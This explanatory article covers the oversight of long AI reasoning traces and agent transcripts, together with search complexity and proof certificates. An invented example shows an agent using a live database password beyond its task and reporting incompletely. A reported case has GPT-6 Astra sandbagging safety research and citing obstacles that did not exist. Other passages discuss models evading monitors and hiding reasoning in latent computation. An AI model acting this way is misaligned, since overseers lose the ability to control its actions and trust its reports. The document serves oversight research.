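# Reasoning traces too long for people to check, and what summaries and selection can do about it

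## What a reasoning trace is and how long traces have become

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024 AI companies have trained them to write at length before answering, because they solve harder problems that way. A person can also read the trace to see how the model arrived at its result, and may find a mistake or a plan to do something forbidden that the finished answer does not show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, recommended that developers invest in this kind of monitoring alongside their other safety methods, but acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour and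 warned that it might be fragile.

All of this assumes that somebody reads the text. Traces are often much longer than a person has time to read, and the work of checking every alternative the model could have pursued can grow exponentially. To reduce the reading, researchers and companies have tried summarising the trace, picking out its important parts, sorting cases so that people see only a few, or asking for a short piece of evidence to use in place of the whole trace. How well these methods work depends on what the reader wants to find out and whether the text contains it.

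### An agent fixes a bug

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps with little human direction.

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop notices that some invoices come out one cent too low and asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent first reasons, in a few sentences, that the program probably rounds each line before adding the lines up, so it should look at the function that computes totals. It then issues a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format that other software carries out. This call opens a file, and the file's text goes back to the model as new input, called the tool result. After more reasoning, the agent makes one call to change two lines of code and another to run the shop's tests. All the tests pass except one, which needs a database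 the agent has no password for. The agent writes that a settings file in a neighbouring folder may contain one. It opens the file, finds the password to the live customer database, and runs the last test against that database. The test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the rounding error and that all tests pass.

The transcript is the stored record of the whole run: the reasoning trace, the tool calls, the tool results and the messages. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) call much the same thing a "trajectory" and argue that many agent failures are visible only there. In the invented case, everything in the agent's closing report is true, but a developer who reads only that report will never learn that a test ran against real customers' data.

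### What a supervisor may want to know

The supervisor is the person who must decide whether the agent's work is acceptable. In the invoice case, the supervisor could use the transcript to answer several questions, which require reading different parts of it.

Whether the result is right is often the easiest question to settle, because the supervisor can check the product without reading the transcript. If an agent changed two lines of code to correct some totals, for example, the supervisor can check that the totals are now right. But much work has no such test. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining whether an observed behaviour is correct the oracle problem, and Huo and colleagues consider it especially acute for agents. The same request can produce different responses that are equally acceptable, and what counts as acceptable may depend on the context and on who is asking.

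To determine whether each action was authorised, the supervisor has to compare the tool calls with some statement of what the agent may do. What the agent wrote before opening the settings file does not affect whether opening it broke the shop's rules. The difficulty is that the supervisor has to check every call. A supervisor who has checked thirty-nine calls out of forty cannot yet say that the agent stayed within its permissions.

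The reasoning trace is the natural place to look for why the agent did something. In the example, the agent opened the file to get one last test to pass. An agent that wanted to copy customer records would have made the same tool call, and the shop would want to respond to the two cases very differently.

Of the four questions, whether anything in the record is dangerous is the hardest to delegate, because the supervisor cannot say in advance what to look for. The danger may lie in a combination of steps that look harmless one at a time. It may also start long before it shows. Huo and colleagues describe how one flawed step early in a run can cascade through the later ones, so that the error surfaces only at the end and it is hard to tell which step caused it.

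### Four ways to read less

A summary is a shorter, newly written text that stands in for a trace or transcript. A summary of the invoice run might state that the agent found a rounding error, changed two lines and confirmed the fix with the shop's tests. That summary would be accurate but would omit the password. Many users of commercial models already read summaries without having chosen to. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that most recent closed models do not display their raw traces. Instead, a smaller model condenses the trace, and the user sees the condensed version. Companies withhold the raw text because a competitor could train its own model on it.

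Selection shows the supervisor only some parts of a trace or transcript, unchanged. The supervisor of the invoice agent might see only the call that opened the settings file and the sentence of reasoning before it. The wording of these lines can't mislead in the way a summary's can, but the supervisor depends on the person or program that chose them to include what matters.

Triage means choosing which whole transcripts a person will see out of, say, a thousand runs. A monitor, which is a model or a simpler classifier, usually does this by reading the transcripts and flagging some of them. It might flag the invoice run because a password appears in it.

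A certificate is evidence that lets someone check a claim without repeating the search that found it. The shop's tests come close to one. The developer can rerun them in a few seconds and see that the totals agree, however many wrong guesses the agent made before it found the rounding error. Of the four methods, using a certificate saves the most reading, but a certificate covers only the claim it was made for. A passing test is evidence that the code works, but it doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to use the customer database.

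### How long the texts are

Traces are long because of how language models compute. Most are transformers, which produce each token by sending their input through a fixed stack of layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a September 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the most advanced models probably have around a hundred layers. A problem that needs more sequential steps than the model has layers can't be worked through in one pass. The model gets around this limit by writing an intermediate result as text, taking that text as input on the next pass, and continuing from there. Each additional token therefore allows another pass through the layers.

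More tokens therefore tend to mean better answers, at a steep rate of exchange. The philosopher Toby Ord, working with data from the research organisation Epoch AI, plotted one reasoning model's score on a set of hard mathematics problems against the number of tokens it wrote. The points lie along a straight line when the token axis is logarithmic. On such a line each equal gain in score multiplies the length by the same factor. If going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 raises the score by some amount, the next gain of that size takes 100,000. (Those round numbers are an illustration and do not come from Ord's chart.)

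Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives average output lengths from Epoch's own benchmark runs of two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the year before. Turning on "extended thinking", the mode in which the newer model writes a long trace, multiplied its output by another ten to twenty, for a combined increase of twenty to sixty times within about a year. An OpenAI chart gives an idea of how long a single answer can be. It plots the accuracy of the gpt-oss models of August 2025 against the combined length of trace and answer, and its length axis extends to 16,000 tokens for a competition mathematics exam and 32,000 for a set of doctoral-level science questions.

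Although traces have grown, newer models often need fewer words for the same problem. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post that reports Epoch AI's figures second-hand, compares two OpenAI models on the same set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini, at its high effort setting, wrote 43 million tokens and got about 27% right. In December 2025 GPT-5.2, at low effort, reached the same score with 5 million. Extrapolating from the Claude figures alone would miss this reduction of nearly nine tenths in eight months. However, the comparison holds the problems and the score fixed, while users can give the more efficient model harder work or turn its effort setting back up.

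Agents produce the longest records, since their transcripts also contain every file they opened and every tool response. Huo and colleagues report that agents resolving issues in software projects often take more than forty steps, and the transcript of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. An agent that handles loan applications might make hundreds of calls to other programs, spread over several subordinate agents.

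Companies also run many agents at the same time. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures about its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, says that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one moment in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures describe the same agents, each agent made a decision about every eighty seconds. At that pace, an agent takes more than forty steps in an hour, if each decision counts as a step.

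### How long a person would need

Suppose a supervisor reads 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult silently reading plain English prose. A transcript of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words, the length of a novel, and takes 5.2 hours to read. A thousand such transcripts take 5,200 hours, or 2.6 working years of 2,000 hours each for one person who does nothing else.

| Text | Tokens | Words | Reading time at 240 words a minute |
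|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at the end of OpenAI's mathematics axis | 16,000 | 12,000 | 50 minutes |
| One answer at the end of its science axis | 32,000 | 24,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| One long agent transcript | 100,000 | 75,000 | 5.2 hours |
| A thousand such transcripts | 100 million | 75 million | 2.6 working years |
| One such transcript for each of 30,000 agents | 3 billion | 2.25 billion | 78 working years |

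The last row is an assumption, because Anthropic's figures, as the press reported them, do not include the length of its transcripts. At one second per decision, one person would need about 139 working years to read a single month's billion decisions.

Even a person skimming at 400 words a minute needs more than three hours to read the single long transcript. At 150 words a minute, which is perhaps more realistic for code and error messages, it takes over eight. These times cover only reading. To judge whether step 31 was authorised, a supervisor may have to go back to step 4 and then look up what the agent's instructions permitted.

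The available evidence suggests that developers should not simply train models to write less. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that longer traces are easier for a monitor to assess, and that a monitor restricted to actions and final outputs does far worse than one that also sees the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper on the same work, notes that a company could choose to deploy a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons briefly. The smaller model would be equally capable and easier to monitor, but the company would pay more for computing.

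Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied a model that had become harder to monitor because its chain of thought had been compressed. They added a training stage that rewards traces for their mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. Monitorability improved for this model and for two others whose traces had deteriorated for different reasons. A short trace can therefore be a poor one, and an automated monitor can benefit from a trace that is too long for a person to check. The difficulty is to give people less to read without shortening the trace itself.

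### What a full reading can miss

Even if a supervisor did find the 5.2 hours, the trace might still omit whatever determined the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be fluent and relevant yet have little to do with that computation, much as a person may give a sensible reason for a choice they made out of habit.

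In 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, behaved oddly when they used it for safety research. According to their account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. To test this impression, the researchers built coding tasks in matched versions, one presented as safety research and the other as work on making models more capable. Graders scored the results against a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work.

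In most of the sessions where researchers had noticed the behaviour, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment. Usually the trace contained at most a brief expression of ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, whom Zvi also quotes, wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy behind the result. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as dubious and also avoids refusing them openly. Either way, a supervisor who read every word of a typical session would not have found the explanation. A comparison of results across matched tasks confirmed the pattern.

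Of the supervisor's questions, low faithfulness most damages the answer to "why", because that answer relies on the reasoning trace. The transcript's record of tool calls, such as the invoice agent opening the settings file, does not depend on the agent's honesty, provided that the software that executes the calls also keeps the log.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A trace can also be incomplete by design. Reasoning in written text is slow because the model has to reduce the result of each pass to a single token before it can go on. Some newer architectures let the model send an intermediate result directly back through its layers, as a long list of numbers, before it writes anything. Engineers call this recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Reasoning that stays inside the model in this way is called latent reasoning. Astral Codex Ten points out that such a list contains thousands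 of numbers and that the science of interpreting them is at an early stage.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in a portion of Astra's architecture, and that safety researchers were alarmed. The method appeals to companies because it lowers costs by using less computing power for each request. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the model can do more work before each token of its trace, and the sparser the trace becomes, the harder it is to understand what the model is trying to do. In the invoice example, the trace might go straight from the failed test to the call that opens the settings file. The supervisor would have less to read and could still see the call, but not the sentence that explained it.

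People disagree about how much of Astra's opacity comes from its architecture. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI attributed the decline in monitorability to the model's greater capability and denied that recurrent depth was responsible. The post accepts that capability is a large part of the cause, but not all of it. OpenAI wrote in its own safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding rests largely on tests in which researchers instructed the model to try. The company had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra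 and Sol*.

The broadest evidence so far is OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). The researchers measured how well a model performs without written reasoning and how far it can control what its trace looks like, taking both as rough indicators of how monitorable it is. Some architectural changes improved performance without written reasoning, as did better basic training, measured by how well a model predicts ordinary text. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI concludes from this that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. It rightly calls both indicators imperfect. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports in its summary of the study that, in some tests, models with more control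 over their traces were no more successful at getting past a monitor.

Outsiders can check very little of this, because companies rarely disclose their architectures. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, asks companies to report opaque serial depth, a measure that Google DeepMind introduced. It is roughly the longest chain of sequential computing steps a model can carry out without passing through readable text. A looped design raises it. The number is a proxy, because it measures how much unwritten reasoning an architecture allows, not how much takes place. But a company could publish it, and have a third party verify it, without revealing the design.

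Redwood Research wants these reports to cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. It also asks companies to publish a policy on how they trade off performance against monitorability, and to run stress tests. In one test, researchers would give a model an ordinary task and a forbidden side task, and prompt or train it to complete the side task unnoticed. A model counts as more monitorable if a monitor reading its trace catches the side task more often.

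Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. It rated the difficulty of the questions partly by how long a person needs to solve them. The result is a lower bound, measured in human working time, on how much reasoning a model could do without a monitor or a human reader seeing any of it.

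Experts disagree about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. The institute warns that if it does, one of the strongest sources of oversight now available will disappear. Supervisors would then have to rely more on the other things the institute says they can inspect: a model's internal activations, its actions, and the messages that agents send one another.

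## Why checking a search can grow exponentially even with good heuristics

A transcript that is twice as long takes about twice as long to read, but the work of checking the choices behind it can grow exponentially, because the number of alternatives can double, or multiply by ten, with every step the agent takes.

People who ask for "the full trace" of an agent's work may mean the text the model wrote. They may instead mean the tree of alternatives, including the options the agent passed over and everything that could have followed from them, or a justification for each alternative it discarded. The developer or user sets a token budget that limits the length of the text, but this budget doesn't limit the size of the tree or the length of the justifications.

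Suppose an agent calls a route-planning program to plan a delivery round with twelve stops. A van can visit twelve stops in 479,001,600 orders. The program may compare millions of them, but the transcript shows only the order it chose, on a single line. A thirteenth stop adds one address to that line and multiplies the number of possible orders by thirteen. If the supervisor then asks why the program rejected the other routes, a complete answer has to cover more than six billion of them, one at a time or in groups.

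### How options multiply

Computer scientists draw such a problem as a search tree. The root is the starting situation, each branch is an option, and a path from the root to a tip is one complete sequence of choices. If there are b options at every step and the task takes d steps, the tree has b × b × … × b = bᵈ paths. With ten options at each of sixty steps, there are 10⁶⁰ paths.

The formula counts paths, and several paths can lead to the same situation. In the 8-puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. UC Irvine's lecture slides *Heuristic Search* put a typical solution at 22 steps with about three options each, so an exhaustive search covers 3.1 × 10¹⁰ paths. But the tiles have only 181,440 reachable arrangements. A program that records the arrangements it has visited can abandon a path when it reaches one of them again, which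 saves nearly all of the work in this puzzle. In larger problems, though, the number of distinct situations can itself grow exponentially.

### What a heuristic saves

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging how promising an option is without following it to the end. For the 8-puzzle, a program can estimate how many moves are left by counting the tiles that are out of place. Adding up how far each tile is from its proper position gives a better estimate.

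The effective branching factor is the number of options per step that a search still explores after its heuristics discard the rest. The University of Washington's *Informed (Heuristic) Search* shows how to calculate it. If a search explored N situations and found a solution d steps deep, the effective branching factor is the number B for which N = 1 + B + B² + … + Bᵈ, which is the number of situations in a tree d steps deep with B branches at every point.

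The textbook chapter *Solving Problems by Searching* reports measurements on random 8-puzzles. When the solution was 24 steps away, a search that counted misplaced tiles generated 39,135 situations on average, for an effective branching factor of 1.48. A search that used the sum of distances generated 1,641, for a factor of 1.26. This small difference in branching factor corresponded to about 24 times as many situations. Both heuristics were far better than none. When the solution was only 12 steps away, a search without a heuristic generated about 3.6 million situations, compared with 73 using the sum of distances.

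In a task of sixty steps the differences are larger still:

| Options explored per step | Paths over 60 steps | Paths over 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁶⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |
| 1.5 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 1.1 | about 300 | about 93,000 |

A heuristic that reduces the options at each step from ten to an average of 1.5 removes almost all the paths through a sixty-step task, but a supervisor who spent one second on each remaining path would still need more than 1,100 years. With an average of 1.1 options, the supervisor would finish in about five minutes. Better heuristics can therefore make an infeasible check easy, provided that the task stays the same length. At 255 steps, an average of 1.1 leaves about as many paths as an average of 1.5 does at sixty. Small misjudgements of the average also matter. If the supervisor assumes 1.1 over sixty steps and the true figure is 1.2, there are about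 56,000 paths to check instead of 300.

Researchers have disagreed about whether heuristics lower the branching factor. Richard Korf and his colleagues concluded that a heuristic in effect shortens the search by a constant number of steps and leaves the factor unchanged. With ten options per step, taking five steps off a sixty-step task would still leave 10⁵⁵ paths. Dinh (2008), in *Serious Flaws in Korf et al.'s Analysis on Time Complexity of A\**, objects that their proof applies a formula at every depth of the tree when it holds only deep in the tree, and that their bound, even if correct, would not rule out a lower factor. The dispute affects how much a heuristic helps, but on either view the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the task. Dinh also concedes that when a problem has many nearly optimal solutions, even an accurate heuristic may do no better than brute force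 in the worst case.

### When the heuristic is off by one step

In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) studied this difficulty for A* (pronounced "A-star"), a standard search algorithm from 1968. A* keeps a list of the situations it has reached. For each one, it adds the number of steps taken so far to the heuristic's estimate of the steps still needed. It always continues from the situation with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete plan that A* selects is a shortest possible plan. To guarantee this, A* must examine every situation whose total is below the length of the best plan, because the estimates don't rule out a shorter plan through any of them.

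With a perfect heuristic, A* could go straight to the goal. Helmert and Röger assumed an almost perfect one, which underestimated the remaining distance by the same small constant everywhere, such as one step. They then counted the situations that A* would still have to explore in benchmark planning problems.

In the Gripper benchmark, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With four balls, the shortest plan has eleven actions. The robot picks up two balls, moves, puts them down, returns, and does the same with the other two. It can start with any of six pairs, and all six lead to an eleven-action plan. If the heuristic's estimate of the remaining actions is one too low, each pair looks like the start of a ten-action plan, and A* has to follow up all six before it can rule out a ten-action plan.

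With more balls, there are exponentially many groups that the robot could already have moved partway through an optimal plan. For n balls, the number of possible situations is

S = 2 × (2ⁿ + 2n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n(n − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻²).

The terms in the brackets count the situations in which the robot carries no balls, one ball or two, and the factor of 2 accounts for which room it is in. Helmert and Röger proved that, for an even number of balls and an error of one or two steps, A* must explore S/2 − 3 situations. For four balls, that is 125 out of 256. For sixteen balls, the best plan has only 47 actions, but A* must explore 5,046,269 situations out of about ten million. The University of Washington's formula then gives an effective branching factor of about 1.35. If the error is three steps or more, A* must explore nearly every situation, so the heuristic gives it essentially no advantage over a blind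 search.

They found the same pattern in other problems. In one elevator problem, ten passengers wait on ten different floors, all going to the ground floor. The best plan has 22 steps. With an error of four steps, A* must explore more than 98% of some 650,000 situations. In Blocksworld, where a robotic arm rearranges towers of blocks, the task is to move the top block of a tower to the bottom. With an error of one step, A* must explore 32 situations for a tower of five blocks, 17,045 for ten and 103,071,652 for fifteen. The blocks that the arm sets aside can be grouped in many ways, and A* cannot rule these groupings out without exploring them.

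Helmert and Röger also calculated the counts for tasks from planning competitions, to see whether the theorems described only contrived cases. The counts clearly grew exponentially in Gripper and two versions of the elevator problem. The results for Blocksworld and Logistics, a parcel-delivery problem, were less conclusive but seemed to follow a similar trend.

A slightly worse estimate can also greatly increase the work. In the largest Blocksworld task measured, the count rose from 411 situations at an error of one to 21,135 at an error of five. *Online Speedup Learning for Optimal Planning* (2014) cites these experiments as evidence that the work typically also grows exponentially with the error. Gripper is an exception because the count already includes almost every possible situation when the error is small.

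Real heuristics are much less accurate than this. In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) found that the better common ones usually give estimates proportional to the true distance to the goal, so their error grows with that distance. Others can underestimate the distance by arbitrarily large factors.

### Which problems escape

Helmert and Röger name no benchmark domain as an exception to their result. Their theorems cover three domains from the group whose best plans are easiest to approximate, and they state that similar theorems hold for most of the others in that group. The known exceptions depend on the shape of the search space. In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that the work grows only in proportion to the length of the solution if the heuristic's error is constant, the branching factor is fixed, there is a single goal, and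 no two paths lead to the same situation. In such a tree, each step off the right path adds two steps to the true total, because it has to be undone, so the search can detect a wrong turn after a few steps. In Gripper, most of the alternatives are equally good ways of doing the job, so the search can't rule them out like this.

According to the University of Washington slides, A* takes exponential time unless the heuristic's error grows no faster than the logarithm of the true distance. An error of one step easily meets that condition, but A* still takes exponential time on Gripper, so a small error is enough only when the search space also has the right shape.

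Changing the search method can help when a better estimate does not. If a program treats the balls in Gripper as interchangeable, it only has to track how many are in each room, how many the robot is carrying and where the robot is. If the arms are interchangeable too, a task with sixteen balls has 96 situations instead of ten million. Helmert and Röger note that a planner using this symmetry can solve arbitrarily large Gripper tasks quickly, but that researchers have few general ways to exploit symmetry. For some domains where optimal planning is easy, programs can also compute a perfect heuristic in reasonable time.

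The easiest way to avoid exponential growth is to accept any working plan instead of looking for the best one. Planners that do this solved all twenty standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, while two of the best planners of the time that had to find a shortest plan could solve at most eight. According to Helmert and Röger, the main difficulty is proving that no shorter plan exists, rather than finding the shortest one.

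### Options that a language model never writes down

The gap between finding a good course of action and establishing that there was no better one carries over to language models, even though they do not run A* when they reason and these theorems are not about them. A person with excellent judgement can quickly dismiss the bad options and still face many that look about equally good.

A single chain of thought records one path through the search tree, sometimes with backtracking where the model gives up on an idea and tries another. It leaves out every option the model never mentioned, and there can be many. In the Game of 24, for example, the player has to combine four numbers into 24 by ordinary arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The first step has 36 options, because there are six pairs of numbers and six ways to combine each pair, counting both orders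 of subtraction and division. The second step has 18 options and the last has 6, for a total of 3,888 paths.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on a hundred fairly hard arithmetic games. With a single chain of thought, it solved 4% of them. About 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first equation, or roughly the first three words. A reader of such a trace would see "4 + 9" but learn nothing about the other 35 ways to begin.

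The researchers then had the model write several possible next equations and rate each resulting position's chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Their program kept only the five best positions and repeated the process. The success rate rose to 74%. It was 45% when the program kept only one position at each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes this method as a generalisation of the chain of thought from a line to a tree.

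A tree search leaves a much longer record. On a puzzle that takes three steps, it generated about 5,500 tokens per game, while a hundred separate chains together took 6,700, or about 67 each. Writing down some of the branches made the text about eighty times as long. A supervisor can't tell from length alone whether a trace is short because the problem was easy, because the model didn't write down the alternatives it discarded, or because it never considered any.

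Even a written judgment on a discarded option can be wrong. Yao and colleagues tested the method on small crosswords, where the search abandoned a position if the model judged that some remaining word could not fit. The model sometimes rejected correct answers because it did not recognise a rare word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, results were worse overall, but the search reached the correct solution in four of twenty games, including three that the version with pruning had not solved within its limit of a hundred steps. To catch such an error, a supervisor would have to check the model's reason for the rejection, not just that it gave one.

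Researchers can also estimate how many texts a model might have written instead. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how widely language models spread their probability over possible next tokens, expressed as an average number of plausible choices. For two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (smaller models trained on its output), the average was 1.23. If that average held for 1,000 tokens, there would be about 10⁹⁰ plausible texts.

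The number of decisions is far smaller than that figure, since many of those texts would differ only in wording and the model considers hardly any of them. Yang and colleagues also found that the choice usually narrows as a model writes. When they made one of the reasoning models start afresh from the 25th token of an answer, accuracy fell, and when they did so from the 200th, it fell sharply. They take this as a sign that the model had committed to a particular line of reasoning. In a simple test with agents, the choice widened again after a message said that part of the plan had become impossible. A supervisor looking for decisions that could have gone differently might therefore begin with the tool results that disrupted the agent's plan, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

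### Whether the chosen path is enough

For many purposes, a supervisor can ignore the alternatives and check only the chosen path, because only that path had any effect on the world. Anyone can confirm that (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) makes 24 without seeing the other 3,887 paths. Whether the agent was authorised to open a file also depends only on what it did and what the rules allowed. In these cases, the work of checking grows with the length of the path, not the size of the search tree.

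The objection fails when the supervisor wants to confirm that the agent missed no better or safer option. The agent that fixed the invoice program, for example, could have asked the developer for a test database instead of using the live one, or reported that one test had not run. Finding one such alternative is enough to show that a safer option existed, but to show that there was none, the supervisor must rule out every alternative, and the transcript may not mention any of them. Safety is also harder to measure than length, because a program can count steps, but someone has to decide how a small risk to customers' data compares with a day's delay.

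Sometimes a short argument rules out all the alternatives, as when four ones are too small to make 24, but many problems have no known argument of that kind. A company can often avoid checking alternatives by setting limits instead of requiring comparisons. For example, if agents must never connect to the live database, a supervisor only has to check the path the agent took. The supervisor would also have to consider paths the agent did not take if the rule were to choose the least risky way to finish a task.

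### Many agents at once

When several agents work together, the supervisor may also need to know how they affected one another. The number of pairs among n agents is n(n − 1)/2, so 1,000 agents make 499,500 pairs. At one second per pair, a person could check them all in about three and a half working weeks. The roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic had working at once in August 2026 would make about 450 million pairs, which would take 62 working years to check at the same pace.

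This growth is quadratic, much slower than exponential growth. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs, while doubling the number of steps in a search squares the number of paths. A message log can reduce the work further, because most pairs may never have exchanged a message, although agents can also influence each other through shared files. But checking pairs is enough only if every problem would be visible in the interaction between two agents. A thousand agents can form more than 166 million groups of three, and about 10³⁰¹ groups of all sizes.

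## When a short argument can stand in for a long one

A completed sudoku takes a minute or two to check, however long it took to solve. A reader only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the digits printed at the start are still in place. Like the shop's tests in the invoice example, the completed grid is a certificate.

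The grid certifies only that the puzzle has a solution. Showing that the solution is unique requires ruling out every other way of filling the empty cells. A supervisor checking whether an agent missed a safer option has the same difficulty. Certificates for such claims exist, but they can be enormous.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither group contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that no such split exists. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split this way, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

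The certificate that a split works is like the sudoku's. It is a list of which number goes into which group, and a computer can check it in a second. Showing that no split of 7,825 numbers works is much harder, because there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide them into two groups, a number with 2,356 digits.

The researchers first translated the question into logic. Each number became a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple became a rule that its three numbers must not all be in the same group. They could drop many of these rules. If a number belongs to only one triple, that triple's rule can always be satisfied by placing the number last, in whichever group works. Dropping one triple may leave another number with only one, so they repeated the step until they could drop no more triples, which left 3,745 numbers. Because the two groups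 are interchangeable, the researchers also put 2,520, the number in the most triples, in the first group, which halved the remaining cases.

A program then split the problem into smaller ones. It tried a number in each group and followed the immediate consequences. If 3 and 4 are in the first group, for example, 5 has to go in the second. The program estimated how strongly each choice constrained the remaining numbers, and branched on a number for which both choices constrained them strongly. This produced a million subproblems, each defined by between 12 and 49 choices. The program split these again into billions of smaller cases, and a second program solved them, reusing facts it had derived in one case to solve the next.

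Heule and colleagues estimated that the work would take 300,000 hours of processor time with the splitting program's standard settings. They reduced this to 35,000 hours, or about two days on 800 processors, by manually adjusting the constants in the heuristic that decides where to branch, though billions of cases still remained.

The programs recorded their reasoning as a long list of steps, most of which add a rule to the problem. A checking program confirms that each added rule could not have made a solvable problem unsolvable. The last step adds a contradiction, which makes the problem unsolvable, so the original problem must have been unsolvable too. The checker also has to confirm that the million subproblems together cover every possibility. The whole proof is almost 200 terabytes. At six bytes per word and 240 words a minute, a person would need more than a million working years to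 read it.

Even compressed, the proof took up 14 terabytes, which was still too much to share, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte certificate that contains only the list of cases. Anyone can run the solver on these cases to regenerate the full proof, which takes about 13,000 processor hours, and then check it in another 16,000. Checking the result from the certificate takes nearly as much computing as finding it did.

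People don't have to trust the search. A bad heuristic would have slowed the programs, but it could not have made a sound checker accept a false proof. People still need to trust the checker and the translation of the question into logic. The translation program has 19 lines, so a person can read it.

The researchers also found a short explanation of why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each of these pairs forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go in either group. The explanation is easy to follow, but a reader has to trust that every valid split places those four numbers this way. Heule and colleagues describe machine-made proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and they leave open whether this theorem has a proof that people could read.

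### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can now get certificates for much more varied results by writing them in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author states a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten long-standing problems, from sphere packing to group theory. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

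noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, notes that the release included a list of twelve main results, with the location of each formal statement and the axioms its proof uses. Someone who wants to check the translation can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. OpenAI's file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

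On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

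Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

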